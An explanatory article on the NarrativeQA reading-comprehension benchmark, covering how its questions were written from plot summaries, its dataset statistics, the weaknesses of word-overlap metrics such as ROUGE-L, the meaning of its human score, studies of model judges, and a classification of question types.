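# NarrativeQA and the testing of reading comprehension over whole books and film scripts

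## What NarrativeQA is and how it was built

NarrativeQA is a set of 46,765 questions about books and film scripts, for testing whether a computer program can understand a long story. Seven researchers at the University of Oxford and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it in December 2017. The program gets a whole novel or screenplay and a question, and has to produce a short answer. One question about the script of *Ghostbusters II* is "How is Oscar related to Dana?", and the answer is "her son". People wrote all the questions and answers from plot summaries, without the books or scripts in front of them. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) chose this method, described in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, to get questions about the story as a whole, which a program could not answer by finding one sentence with the right words in it.

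*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) calls NarrativeQA the most widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) for question answering on narrative text. Several later collections of long-text tests include it, among them LongBench and HELMET.

### Reading tests for machines

A reading comprehension test for machines works much like one for schoolchildren, with a text and questions about it to answer. In a simple example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the text is a paragraph on the weather and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" To reach the answer, "gravity", a reader has to find the statement that precipitation falls "under gravity" and work out that "under" introduces a cause here and not a location. The makers of the test keep a human-written answer to each question, called the reference answer, and a scoring rule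 compares the program's answer with it.

Most of these sets also supply training material, and their makers divide the questions into three parts. A program learns from the training part, its developers adjust it on the validation part, and they should report its score on the test part, which the program has not seen before.

Researchers measure the length of a text in tokens, a term with two meanings. In NarrativeQA's figures, a token is a word or a punctuation mark, so "Who is Miss Delmer?" has five. Today's language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, split text into tokens that can be smaller than a word. OpenAI says one of these tokens is about three-quarters of an English word, but that the count varies by model.

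A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from what the model learned in training. Most generative models of a few years ago could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*, which equates a million tokens with eight English novels of average length. An average NarrativeQA story has about 60,000 tokens by the dataset's count, far too many for an 8,000-token window. The longest has 430,061, which could be as many as 570,000 model tokens at OpenAI's conversion rate. That is too many for the 500,000-token window that Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives for Claude Fable 5, but it fits easily into the million tokens of Claude Fable 5.2.

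In 2017 no model had a context window near that size. The neural networks of the time, programs that learn from examples by adjusting internal values, either read a text one token at a time or computed a weight for every token. Kočiský and colleagues judged both methods computationally infeasible for texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they split the work between two programs, now called a retriever and a reader.

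First, the retriever cuts the story into 200-word passages, computes a numerical representation of each passage and of the question, and keeps the few passages most similar to the question. It joins these in story order, with a marker between passages. The reader then answers from this much shorter text. If the retriever has missed the right passage, the reader has little relevant information to use. Novels are hard to search because their passages all resemble one another, the question is short, and the characters it names probably appear throughout the book.

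### What earlier tests got wrong

By 2017 there were already several large reading tests. Kočiský and colleagues complained that a program could do well on them by matching words, without real comprehension. Four of the seven researchers had helped build one of those tests.

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) introduced the CNN/Daily Mail test in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*. Both news sites summarized each article in a few bullet points. The researchers collected 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, then replaced one name in each bullet point with a blank. The program had to read the article and fill in the blank. This gave them roughly a million questions without anyone having to write one. They also replaced the names in the articles with numbered markers, so that a program could not rely on prior information about the people in the news.

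Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, went through 100 of the CNN questions by hand to see how much reading they required. In 13 of them, the words around the blank also appeared around the answer in the article. In 41, exactly one sentence of the article paraphrased the bullet point, and in 19, some partial overlap was enough to identify the answer. Only 2 required more than one sentence. Errors in the automatic handling of names had spoiled another 8, and the remaining 17 were ambiguous or too hard even for a person. A fairly simple neural network got 73.6% of the CNN questions right, which Chen and colleagues thought was close to the best achievable score.

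SQuAD, the source of the weather question, has 107,785 questions written by people about 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers hired online read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted each answer in the text. Every answer is therefore a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. This makes scoring easy, but it rules out any question whose answer does not appear word for word in the text.

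SQuAD questions also rarely needed more than one sentence of the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of them and found that 13.6% needed more than one, including cases where the reader only has to work out what a pronoun refers to. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) examined a sample of 50. One was unanswerable from the paragraph, and 92% of the rest needed a single sentence. Min, Zhong and colleagues then trained a strong SQuAD program on just the sentence containing the answer. It scored 85.1 on F1, a measure of the words that an answer shares with the reference, slightly higher than the 83.1 for the same program with the whole paragraph.

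Other sets had other troubles:

- MCTest consists of 660 short stories for children with multiple-choice questions, and over half of its questions do need several sentences. But it has only 2,640 questions, too few to train a neural network on.
- MS MARCO, which starts from real search queries, allowed answers in free text. Nothing stopped its writers from copying, and many of the answers are word-for-word extracts.
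- SearchQA took its questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so their writers had not looked at the documents at all. But 80% of its answers are one or two words long, and most are names.

Kočiský and colleagues suspected that the single-sentence problem came largely from the way people wrote the questions. Someone asked to write a question about a paragraph on the screen tends to pick one sentence and rephrase it as a question. SQuAD's makers had already asked for original wording and disabled copy and paste, but this did not solve the problem. The NarrativeQA team therefore decided to keep the text away from the people writing the questions.

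*MovieQA* (Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) had already used much the same method for films, because showing whole films to question writers is slow and expensive. The writers instead read the Wikipedia plot synopsis one paragraph at a time, and had to phrase each question so that someone who had only watched the film could answer it. They produced 14,944 multiple-choice questions on 408 films. Tapaswi and colleagues remarked that working from the plot pushed the writers into asking "story-like questions", which NarrativeQA's makers also wanted. NarrativeQA applies the method to long texts and drops the multiple choice.

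### How the questions came about

Kočiský and colleagues first collected books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and film scripts from fan sites, chiefly the Internet Movie Script Database. They wanted fiction for two reasons. A novel is largely self-contained, so if the author makes up a word, such as "muggle" in the Harry Potter books, readers learn what it means from the book itself. Well-known fiction also has good summaries, usually by people who know the work only as readers and who retell it in their own words.

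The team then paired stories with Wikipedia plot summaries by title. Because a novel and its film adaptation often share a title, human annotators checked every pair. They judged whether the story and summary were both about a book or both about a film and, for a series, whether they belonged to the same instalment from the same year. Some wrong pairs still got through. This step limited the size of the collection, because stories were plentiful but far fewer had a usable summary.

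The team then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to write the questions. Each worker saw only a summary and wrote ten questions with answers. Each summary ended up with about thirty questions, so around three workers must have worked on it.

The team's central instruction to workers was to imagine they were setting a test for students who had read the full story but not the summary. A good question would therefore make sense to someone who knew the book and be specific enough to have one answer in a text of several hundred pages. The team also asked for a variety of questions, about characters, events and why things happened. It told workers to avoid yes/no questions, questions about the author or actors, and superfluous detail. Workers were to use their own words, and a script on the web page blocked copying from the summary.

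Answers had to be grammatical but could be a single word or a phrase, because the team felt that a full sentence often sounds artificial as a reply to a factual question. The sample displayed on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, includes questions on the novel *Percival Keene*. One asks how Percival gets even with the teacher who took his fireworks, and the answer is that he sets them off while the teacher is sitting on them.

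In the last step, the team asked the workers to judge whether the summary contained an answer to each question and, if it did, to write one. This gave each question its second reference answer and also served as a quality check. The workers judged 2.3% of the questions, or roughly 1,100, unanswerable. Both this check and the question writing relied on the summaries, and the team never asked anyone to answer the questions from the book.

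### Size and lengths

The team divided the collection by story, so that no book or script appears in more than one part. A program trained on thirty questions about *Ghostbusters II* will therefore not be tested on that film. The figures below are from Kočiský and colleagues, with sums, weighted averages and overall maximums in the last column.

| | Training | Validation | Test | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
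| Stories | 1,102 | 115 | 355 | 1,572 |
| Books | 548 | 58 | 177 | 783 |
| Film scripts | 554 | 57 | 178 | 789 |
| Questions | 32,747 | 3,461 | 10,557 | 46,765 |
| Average tokens in a summary | 659 | 638 | 654 | 656 |
| Average tokens in a story | 62,528 | 62,743 | 57,780 | about 61,500 |
| Longest summary, in tokens | 1,161 | 1,189 | 1,148 | 1,189 |
| Longest story, in tokens | 430,061 | 418,265 | 404,641 | 430,061 |

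The text of the paper twice gives the number of stories as 1,567, but the table adds up to 1,572. The journal version that Kočiský and colleagues published in May 2018 has the same two figures and no explanation. Later work generally follows the table. Mou and colleagues (2021), for example, count 783 books and 789 scripts in *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*. The difference of five stories is too small to affect any result.

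The average story is over ninety times as long as its summary, so one sentence of a summary may cover a whole chapter. The questions average a little under ten tokens and the answers a little under five. About 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary, but only about 30% do in the story. For the other 70% or so, a program that can only copy a passage from the story can at best approximate the reference answer.

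### Two settings and two tasks

NarrativeQA uses the same questions for two tests. In the full-story setting, the system gets the whole book or script but not the summary. In the summary setting, it gets only the summary, which the workers used to write the questions. These names come from Mou and colleagues, and other sources call the settings "stories only" and "summaries only".

The full-story setting is much harder than the summary setting. A summary of 650 tokens is about as long as a short news article, and Kočiský and colleagues described the summary setting as similar in scope to the earlier tests, although plot summaries have more characters and a more complicated order of events. NarrativeQA was built for the full-story setting, which they called intractable for the neural networks of 2017 without some further device such as a retriever.

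Both settings are still in use, and both are called NarrativeQA. In September 2026, *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* reported results using the summaries as the documents. In August 2026, *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* used ten complete screenplays and their 295 questions.

In either setting, a system can be given one of two tasks. In answer generation, it writes its own answer, and a word-overlap metric scores that answer by the words it shares with the two reference answers. In answer selection, which is easier, the system ranks the thirty or so answers that belong to the same story, and its score depends on how near the top it puts the right one for the question. Kočiský and colleagues included selection to measure comprehension separately from writing skill, since a system might identify Oscar correctly but phrase the answer badly.

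### Links in place of texts

Anyone who wanted to run the full-story test in 2017 had to download the stories first, because DeepMind's release contained the questions, answers and Wikipedia summaries but only web addresses for the stories. The README file, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes two small programs included in the release. One downloads the stories from their original sites. The other compares the size of each downloaded file with that of the file the researchers used, as a rough check that the text is the same.

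Web pages change and disappear, so two groups that download the stories a year apart may test on different texts without knowing it. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, did not know why DeepMind had held back the pages, but thought it important that everyone evaluate on the same copy. On 20 December 2017, he downloaded the whole collection and put it online. Nearly all the files were within 3.5% of their expected size, but one was off by almost 99%. According to the README, the small differences came from how punctuation was encoded.

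Cho's worry was justified. A later version of the dataset on Hugging Face came with a warning that the original links were sometimes broken, and users had to download the stories by hand. For their 2025 revision, Bonomo and colleagues found that some of the books' original addresses no longer worked, so they used mirror copies of Project Gutenberg.

### The argument for the benchmark

Kočiský and colleagues give reasons why a good score on NarrativeQA should count as evidence of understanding, but these are spread across the paper and never set out as a single argument. The reconstruction below has four premises and a conclusion, and it concerns only the full-story setting.

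1. **The questions are about the story and not about a passage of it, because their writers saw only a summary.** A worker who has never had the book on the screen cannot pick out a sentence of it and turn it into a question. Kočiský and colleagues put this as a matter of likelihood: such questions are much less likely to come from one local stretch of the text.

2. **Answering a question takes information from several parts of the text.** The first premise is supposed to make this one probable, and other researchers have taken the same step. *ReadTwice* (2021), on a system for very long documents, has it that the way the questions came about encourages them to draw on distant parts of a document. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) is a little more careful: answers "may require" putting together scattered information. Kočiský and colleagues also had some direct evidence, from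 a small examination by hand of three films. Most of the questions there required a segment at least several paragraphs long, and some required several segments from different places. In the script of *Jacob's Ladder*, one question asks which injury eventually kills Jacob. The bayonet goes into Jacob's stomach early in the script, but only at the very end does a doctor in a field hospital pronounce him dead, so a reader needs both scenes.

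3. **The reference answers are right, and the scoring recognises a right answer when a system gives one.** Two people answered each question, and the second found nearly all of them answerable. Having two references also gives a correct answer two chances to match, in case it uses different words from the first. Without this premise a score would say nothing about how many questions a system had really got right.

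4. **A system cannot get the answer without the text.** This is the premise for which the paper argues least directly. The nearest thing to it is the remark that fiction is self-contained. Strictly, that means the book is enough to answer the question, whereas the argument needs the further claim that nothing else is enough: neither a lucky guess from the wording of the question nor prior knowledge of the plot.

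If all four hold, a system with a high score must have given many right answers, got them from the text, and put them together from different parts of it. A high score in the full-story setting would therefore show comprehension of the whole story.

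## How answers are scored and what the human score means

The third premise of that argument needs a scoring rule that gives right answers high scores and wrong answers low ones. Kočiský and colleagues took ROUGE-L from research on automatic summaries, and BLEU and METEOR from machine translation. All three measure word overlap, and a computer can calculate them for all 10,557 test questions in moments, with the same result every time. But the calculations don't use the story, so a right answer in unexpected words gets a low score.

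### Scoring by shared words

Several groups working on NarrativeQA have used ROUGE-L as their main metric. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) defines it using the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" has three of those words in the same order, while "the gunman kill police" has only two, "the gunman".

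Let LCS be the number of words in this series, m the number of words in the reference, and n the number in the system's answer. Then:

- Recall, R = LCS / m, is the share of the reference that the answer covers.
- Precision, P = LCS / n, is the share of the answer that matches the reference.
- ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P).

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and the formula simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n). Lin's two sentences then score 0.75 and 0.50. With a very large β, only recall matters. If there are several references, the answer's final score is its highest score against any one of them. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

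The *Ghostbusters II* question shows how this can go wrong. The reference answer to "How is Oscar related to Dana?" is "her son". Suppose one system answers "Oscar is Dana's son" and another answers "her brother". The right answer has four words, counting "Dana's" as one, and shares only "son" with the reference, so it gets 2 × 1 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. The wrong answer has two words and shares "her", so it gets 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50. The wrong answer scores higher because "her" counts as much as "son" and every extra word lowers precision.

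Setting β very high would only produce a tie, because both answers cover half of the reference. A second reference can help more, depending on what the second worker happens to write. If another worker had written "Oscar is her son", the right answer would share three words with it and score 0.75, while the wrong one would stay at 0.50.

The other word-overlap metrics differ in what they count as a match:

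- F1 also combines precision and recall, but ignores word order. Both of Lin's sentences about the gunman get 0.75. The two answers about Oscar get the same scores as with ROUGE-L.
- Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise.
- BLEU is based on precision. BLEU-1 looks at single words, and BLEU-4 combines the results for runs of one, two, three and four words. It suits NarrativeQA badly, since an answer like "her son" contains no run of four words at all.
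- METEOR also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, such as "kill" and "killed". It gives recall more weight than precision, so a long answer loses less.

### Ranking thirty answers

The answer-selection task has its own score, the mean reciprocal rank. A system gets 1 for a question if it ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The final score is the average over all questions.

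A system that sorts thirty answers at random is equally likely to put the right one in any position. On average it will score

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30) / 30 = 3.995 / 30 = 0.133.

Kočiský and colleagues report the same figure for random ranking. Their best system in the full-story setting scored 0.179 on the test questions, which is not much better. A system that always ranked the right answer second would score 0.5 without ever choosing correctly, so the score is not a percentage of right answers, though it is easy to misread as one.

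### What 57 means

Kočiský and colleagues report a human ROUGE-L score of 57.0 out of 100 on the test questions. They calculated it by treating one of the two reference answers to each question as if a system had written it and scoring it against the other. The score therefore measures how similarly two people word their answers, not the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

Two people can agree completely and still get a low score. One question asks why a new crew comes from Liverpool. One reference answer is "because no man will stay on a ship abandoned by rats" and the other is "The ship had been abandoned by rats." They share four words in order, "ship abandoned by rats", out of eleven and seven, so the score is 2 × 4 / (11 + 7) = 0.44. Even "His aunt and uncle" scored against "Aunt and uncle" gets only 0.86. Some of the 43 points between the human score and 100 must also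 come from real mistakes in the references, but ROUGE-L cannot separate these from differences in wording.

The comparison with systems also puts people at a disadvantage. Kočiský and colleagues scored each system's answers against both references, but had only one left to score a human answer against. If an answer gets 0.2 against one reference and 0.6 against the other, a system keeps the 0.6, while a person gets whichever score belongs to the remaining reference.

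Lin foresaw this problem. The original ROUGE software leaves out each reference in turn, scores the system against the rest and averages the results, so that people and systems are compared with the same number of references. With two references, the system in this example would get 0.4. Kočiský and colleagues describe no such correction for NarrativeQA. It could only lower the systems' scores, but by how much is unknown.

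The human answers also came from people who had read only the summary. Kočiský and colleagues note this under their table of full-story results, which repeats the 57.0. Yet they describe a large gap between the programs and human performance, and write in their abstract that people solve the tasks easily. In the full-story setting, the comparison is between a program that has to search a whole book and a person who has read about 650 words. The paper contains no score for people who read the full story.

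Getting a human score on the full stories would take a lot of work. The 355 test stories total over 20 million tokens, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than a thousand hours to read them. People who had read a whole novel might well do worse than people with a summary in front of them, since they would have to remember details from hundreds of pages. They might also do better on questions where the summary is vague or wrong. The score of 57.0, from people who had the summaries, therefore can't be used as the human score on full stories.

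### A program above the human score

In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021), Mou and colleagues trained BART, a language model from 2019, on NarrativeQA's training questions. It reached a ROUGE-L of 66.9 in the summary setting, considerably above the human score of 57.0. Of the two earlier systems they list for comparison, one had also beaten the human score, with 58.8, and the other scored 54.7.

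BART's higher score does not show that it understood the summaries better than people do. The references are human answers, so on this scale a system cannot be more correct than the people who wrote them, but it can match their wording more closely. BART had over 32,000 training questions from which to learn how NarrativeQA's workers usually phrase their answers, including how long they are and whether they begin with "because". The workers had no such training in each other's habits. BART also had the advantage of the second reference.

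The human score of 57.0 has little to do with a limit on comprehension, as an experiment by Kočiský and colleagues shows. They wrote a program that was given the right answer and copied the most similar stretch of the summary. It scored 59.9 without understanding the text. The program needed the answer to find that stretch, but its score shows that words copied from the summary can match a reference answer better than another person's own words do.

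Mou and colleagues also scored BART on the questions with a verb in at least one reference answer, which they used as a sign that the answer describes an event. Its score on these dropped to 55.0, and they concluded that such questions are harder for the reader. This is plausible, but the score may also have dropped because an event can be described in more ways than a name can, so two correct answers will share fewer words. Telling these explanations apart would require the human score on the same questions, which they do not give.

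### Do the metrics agree with people?

These problems would matter little if the metrics still ranked systems in the right order. Bonomo and colleagues tested this on NarrativeQA and on LiteraryQA, their corrected selection of its books. They drew 500 questions from each dataset and had seven language models answer them. Two of the researchers then graded all 7,000 answers from 1 to 5, where 5 meant identical to a reference answer or a faithful paraphrase of one, 3 meant only partly correct, and 1 meant completely wrong. They graded each answer once using only the reference answers and once using the summary as well. They estimated that this took 50 hours, or about 26 seconds per answer if each of them spent that long.

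To compare a metric with the human grades, Bonomo and colleagues averaged each system's scores, ranked the systems, and computed Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 when the rankings agree on half of the pairs.

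They included three model judges, which are language models that grade answers according to written instructions. Prometheus 2 is a small model built for grading, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are general models. Each judge graded the answers once with only the question and reference answers, and once with the plot summary too. The table gives tau for each metric, with the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) in brackets.

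| | NarrativeQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.03 (−0.48 to 0.48) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.43) |
| F1 | 0.03 (−0.48 to 0.48) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.39) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 (−0.48 to 0.42) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.39) |
| METEOR | 0.15 (−0.33 to 0.62) | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.81) |
| Prometheus 2, references only | 0.22 (−0.24 to 0.68) | 0.45 (−0.05 to 0.88) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, references only | 0.31 (−0.14 to 0.78) | 0.37 (−0.14 to 0.81) |
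| GPT-4.1, references only | 0.35 (−0.10 to 0.81) | 0.33 (−0.14 to 0.71) |
| Prometheus 2, with summary | 0.32 (−0.05 to 0.68) | 0.69 (0.33 to 0.98) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with summary | 0.58 (0.20 to 0.90) | 0.52 (0.09 to 0.90) |
| GPT-4.1, with summary | 0.51 (0.09 to 0.90) | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.90) |

Seven systems make 21 pairs. On LiteraryQA, ROUGE-L's 0.06 corresponds to ordering about 11 of these pairs as people do, which is what chance would give. METEOR's 0.44 corresponds to about 15 pairs, and Prometheus 2's 0.69 with the summary to about 18.

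The intervals are very wide because reversing the order of a single pair of systems changes tau by almost 0.10. On LiteraryQA, the intervals for METEOR and for all three judges given the summary lie above zero, so their agreement with people is probably not due to chance. The study cannot show which of these four is best, because METEOR's interval overlaps with every judge's. ROUGE-L's interval also overlaps slightly with that of Prometheus 2. An eighth system would add seven more pairs and could change these results.

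The 0.69 also does not hold for the original questions, where Prometheus 2 was the weakest of the three judges when given the summary. Bonomo and colleagues write that the judges agreed better with people on LiteraryQA than on NarrativeQA, and take this as evidence that their corrections worked. Their figures show two exceptions, GPT-4.1 when given only the references and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when given the summary. The intervals are too wide for either the overall pattern or the exceptions to mean very much.

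### Claude 3.5 Haiku at both ends

The individual scores show the kind of error ROUGE-L produces. Bonomo and colleagues report the following results for the seven systems. Each system received the full text of the LiteraryQA books, cut off where it exceeded the context window. The Prometheus 2 grades come from a sample of the answers.

| System | ROUGE-L | Rank | Prometheus 2 grade (1 to 5) | Rank |
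|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExtLong-8B | 0.416 | 1 | 2.84 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.390 | 2 | 2.98 | 4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.337 | 3 | 3.15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.330 | 4 | 3.12 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.312 | 5 | 2.84 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 6 | 3.30 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.230 | 7 | 2.86 | 5 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks second to last by ROUGE-L but first by the judge's grades, while NExtLong-8B drops from first by ROUGE-L to last by the judge. The two rankings put 13 of the 21 pairs of models in opposite orders.

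The likely cause is length and phrasing. NExtLong-8B's answers matched a reference word for word on 20% of the questions, compared with 4% for Haiku's. Bonomo and colleagues also grouped Haiku's answers by how much their length differed from the references. ROUGE-L and F1 were high when the lengths were similar and low when they differed greatly, while the Prometheus 2 grades stayed fairly steady. The "Oscar is Dana's son" example showed the same problem in a single answer.

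METEOR was steady across lengths too, but it also ranked Haiku sixth, so its better tau does not mean it ranks every system correctly. Haiku's top ranking depends on grades from Prometheus 2, which differed from human judgments on about three pairs in 21 even at its best.

Bonomo and colleagues used Haiku to correct LiteraryQA's questions and references. On the same 138 books, Haiku's ROUGE-L rose from 0.217 with the original questions and references to 0.253 with the corrected ones, while Gemini's barely changed, from 0.229 to 0.230. Bonomo and colleagues attribute the higher scores to cleaner data. Another possible reason is that some references are now in Haiku's style. If so, ROUGE-L on LiteraryQA slightly overrates Haiku, though it still ranks Haiku sixth.

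### Why an earlier study was more favourable

The word-overlap metrics had looked much better in 2019. For *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019), two of the researchers graded 500 NarrativeQA answers from 1 to 5, leaving out any that matched a reference exactly. Kendall's tau with the human grades was 0.58 for ROUGE-L and 0.61 for METEOR. The researchers concluded that existing metrics did fairly well on NarrativeQA but had considerable room for improvement.

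The two studies measured different things, so their results do not really conflict. In the 2019 study, all 500 answers came from one system, and tau measured whether its better answers got higher scores. The 2025 study ranked seven systems by their average scores. Answers from one system have about the same style, so a difference in how many words they share with the reference answers is more likely to reflect a difference in correctness. Style varies between systems, so a metric sensitive to style can rank them in the wrong order even if it ranks each system's own answers reasonably well.

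The 2019 system also read the summary and could copy words from it. The workers had written the references from the same summary, so a right answer would often share words with them. Today's language models use their own words, and in the full-story setting they do not see the summary.

Even so, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues found answers where the metrics failed completely. One question asks who comes to pick up a package, and the references are "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer". The system answered "two men". The summary says that the two men are drug dealers, so the graders gave the answer 5 out of 5, but it scored 0 on both ROUGE-L and METEOR. A metric that compares answers only with the references could not have scored this one correctly, because the references don't mention two men.

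The same group then collected a larger set of human grades from online workers for *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), which included answers from several sources and again compared grades answer by answer. On the NarrativeQA part of the test set, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.50 with the human grades and METEOR 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. The group also trained a small language model to imitate human graders, giving it the passage and the question as well as the reference answer. It reached 0.74, although its training grades came only from other datasets. This early model judge showed how much a grader gains from seeing the text.

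Word overlap can rank systems well on other tests. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of open-ended questions about local knowledge, found correlations above 0.85 between human judgments and metrics such as ROUGE-L and BLEU when comparing systems on text questions. The LiteraryQA result therefore doesn't hold for every test. It depends on the questions, the references and probably how much the systems differ in style. A ROUGE-L score on NarrativeQA is most useful for comparing two versions of the same system, and least useful for comparing a model that gives two-word answers with one that writes sentences.

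### How far to trust a model judge

A model judge that has the summary can mark "two men" as correct, which makes it an obvious replacement for ROUGE-L, and Bonomo and colleagues recommend it for future work. The judges they tested date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models have come out since, but they still have to be checked against human judgments. Several studies from 2026 have done this for related tasks, though none of those below used NarrativeQA.

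Model judges agree well with people on short factual answers, though the gain over counting shared words can be small. In *ListQA* (2026), people marked 3,313 items in lists of facts that three models had produced. A model judge agreed with them on 92.8% of the items, and a rule that accepted any item with a word-overlap score of at least 0.5 agreed on 89.3%.

Judges have more trouble with answers that are partly right. *AuthTrace* (2026), which asks questions about the collected writings of single authors, compared its main judge with one human grader on 200 answers, each scored from 0 to 3. The correlation between their scores was 0.78, and most of the disagreement was over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. NarrativeQA has many questions about why or how something happened, and answers to these can easily be partly right.

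When models rate stories rather than answers, the choice of judge makes a large difference. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) had three people and three models rate 200 retold stories. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings, about the same as one person's with the other two (0.40). Two smaller models built for grading did worse, at 0.25 and 0.30. One of them was M-Prometheus, so the good result for Prometheus 2 on LiteraryQA may not be typical of small judges. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), finds that model ratings rank story-writing systems well but agree only moderately or weakly with human ratings of individual stories. This is a reason to trust a judge's average over 500 answers more than any one of its grades.

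Some researchers check a judge only against itself. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), which presents a system for questions about long stories, collected five verdicts from its judge on each answer, took the majority, and measured how often the five agreed. This shows whether the judge's verdicts vary, but it can't detect a mistake repeated in all five. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measured consistency and accuracy separately, using nine human raters who agreed with each other almost perfectly.

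Agreement with human ratings also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five online workers had already rated. One judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the workers'. The workers agreed well with one another, so carelessness alone does not explain the gap, and the experts' ratings predicted the workers' no better than the judge's scores did. A larger model did not help either.

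For LiteraryQA, the human graders were two of the researchers who had designed the study, and the judges used the same written scale. The agreement of 0.69 is with those two researchers. Other readers would probably give similar grades, because whether an answer is right is less a matter of taste than whether a summary reads well, but Bonomo and colleagues did not test this.

Their grading scale also has a drawback that a better judge would not remove. A correct answer gets a 4 if it adds a minor detail that neither the references nor the summary confirms, and a 3 if the unconfirmed additions are major. A summary leaves out most of what happens in a book, so a system that has read the whole book can lose a point for adding a true detail. Neither the judge nor the human graders had the book to check it against.

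## What the questions ask about characters, time, causes and themes

The first premise of the argument for NarrativeQA is that the questions are about the story rather than a passage of it, because their writers had only a summary. Two groups of researchers have sorted samples of the questions, so this can be checked. Their results seem at first to contradict each other, with about 4% of the questions being about events in one count and about 75% in the other.

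### Kinds of answer

Kočiský and colleagues counted the first words of the training questions. "What" begins 38.0% of them and "who" 23.4%, followed by "why" (9.8%), "how" (8.9%) and "where" (7.5%). Only 1.7% begin with "when". First words only roughly indicate what a question is about. "How is Oscar related to Dana?" is about a family relationship rather than a method, and "In what year did Rogers awaken from his deep slumber?" is about time but doesn't use "when".

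They also sorted a sample of 300 validation questions into categories:

| Category | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Person | 30.5% |
| Description | 24.5% |
| Location | 9.7% |
| Why/reason | 9.4% |
| How/method | 8.1% |
| Event | 4.4% |
| Entity | 4.0% |
| Object | 3.4% |
| Numeric | 3.0% |
| Duration | 1.7% |
| Relation | 1.3% |

Most of these names describe the kind of answer a question calls for. The 1.3% for "relation" represents four questions, and the one about Oscar would presumably belong with them. Kočiský and colleagues also estimate that about 15% of the questions, across the categories, ask for something connected with an event or something that happened before, during or after it.

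### Concepts, events and attributes

In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, Mou and colleagues classified questions using three story elements, concepts, events and attributes, in a scheme meant to give events more weight. Concepts are people, places and things, including names invented for the book. Events are who did what to whom, when and where. Attributes are ages, numbers, states and descriptions, as well as facts about the whole book, such as its era or theme. A question asks either for one of these elements or for a relation between two of them, which gave nine types. Five annotators then sorted 1,000 questions into these types, using the answers as well as the questions.

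The table has one example of each type. The last column shows the ROUGE-L score, out of 100, of the best system Mou and colleagues built for the full-story setting.

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Share | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between concepts | What is the name of Mortimer Treginnis' sister? | Brenda | 11.0% | 40.5 |
| Attribute of a concept | How old is Conan? | Around forty | 12.0% | 34.1 |
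| Person, place or thing in an event | Where was Armitage discovered alive? | Italy | 28.3% | 27.4 |
| Attribute in an event | Where does Lady Dedlock believe Esther to be when the story starts? | She believes her to be dead | 3.4% | 25.9 |
| The action itself | What does Conan do to the Pictish village? | He sets it on fire | 1.8% | 29.6 |
| Cause | Why is Barabas angry at the Maltese governor? | He robbed him | 12.6% | 22.9 |
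| Time | What was Almayer doing when Mrs. Almayer snuck Nina away? | Drinking with the Dutch | 12.6% | 28.0 |
| Nested events | What did Dain vow to come back and help Almayer with? | Finding the gold mine | 15.4% | 23.0 |
| Book attribute | Where did the majority of the story occur? | London | 2.9% | 23.1 |

In a nested question, one event is part of another. For example, Dain makes a vow about the search for the gold mine.

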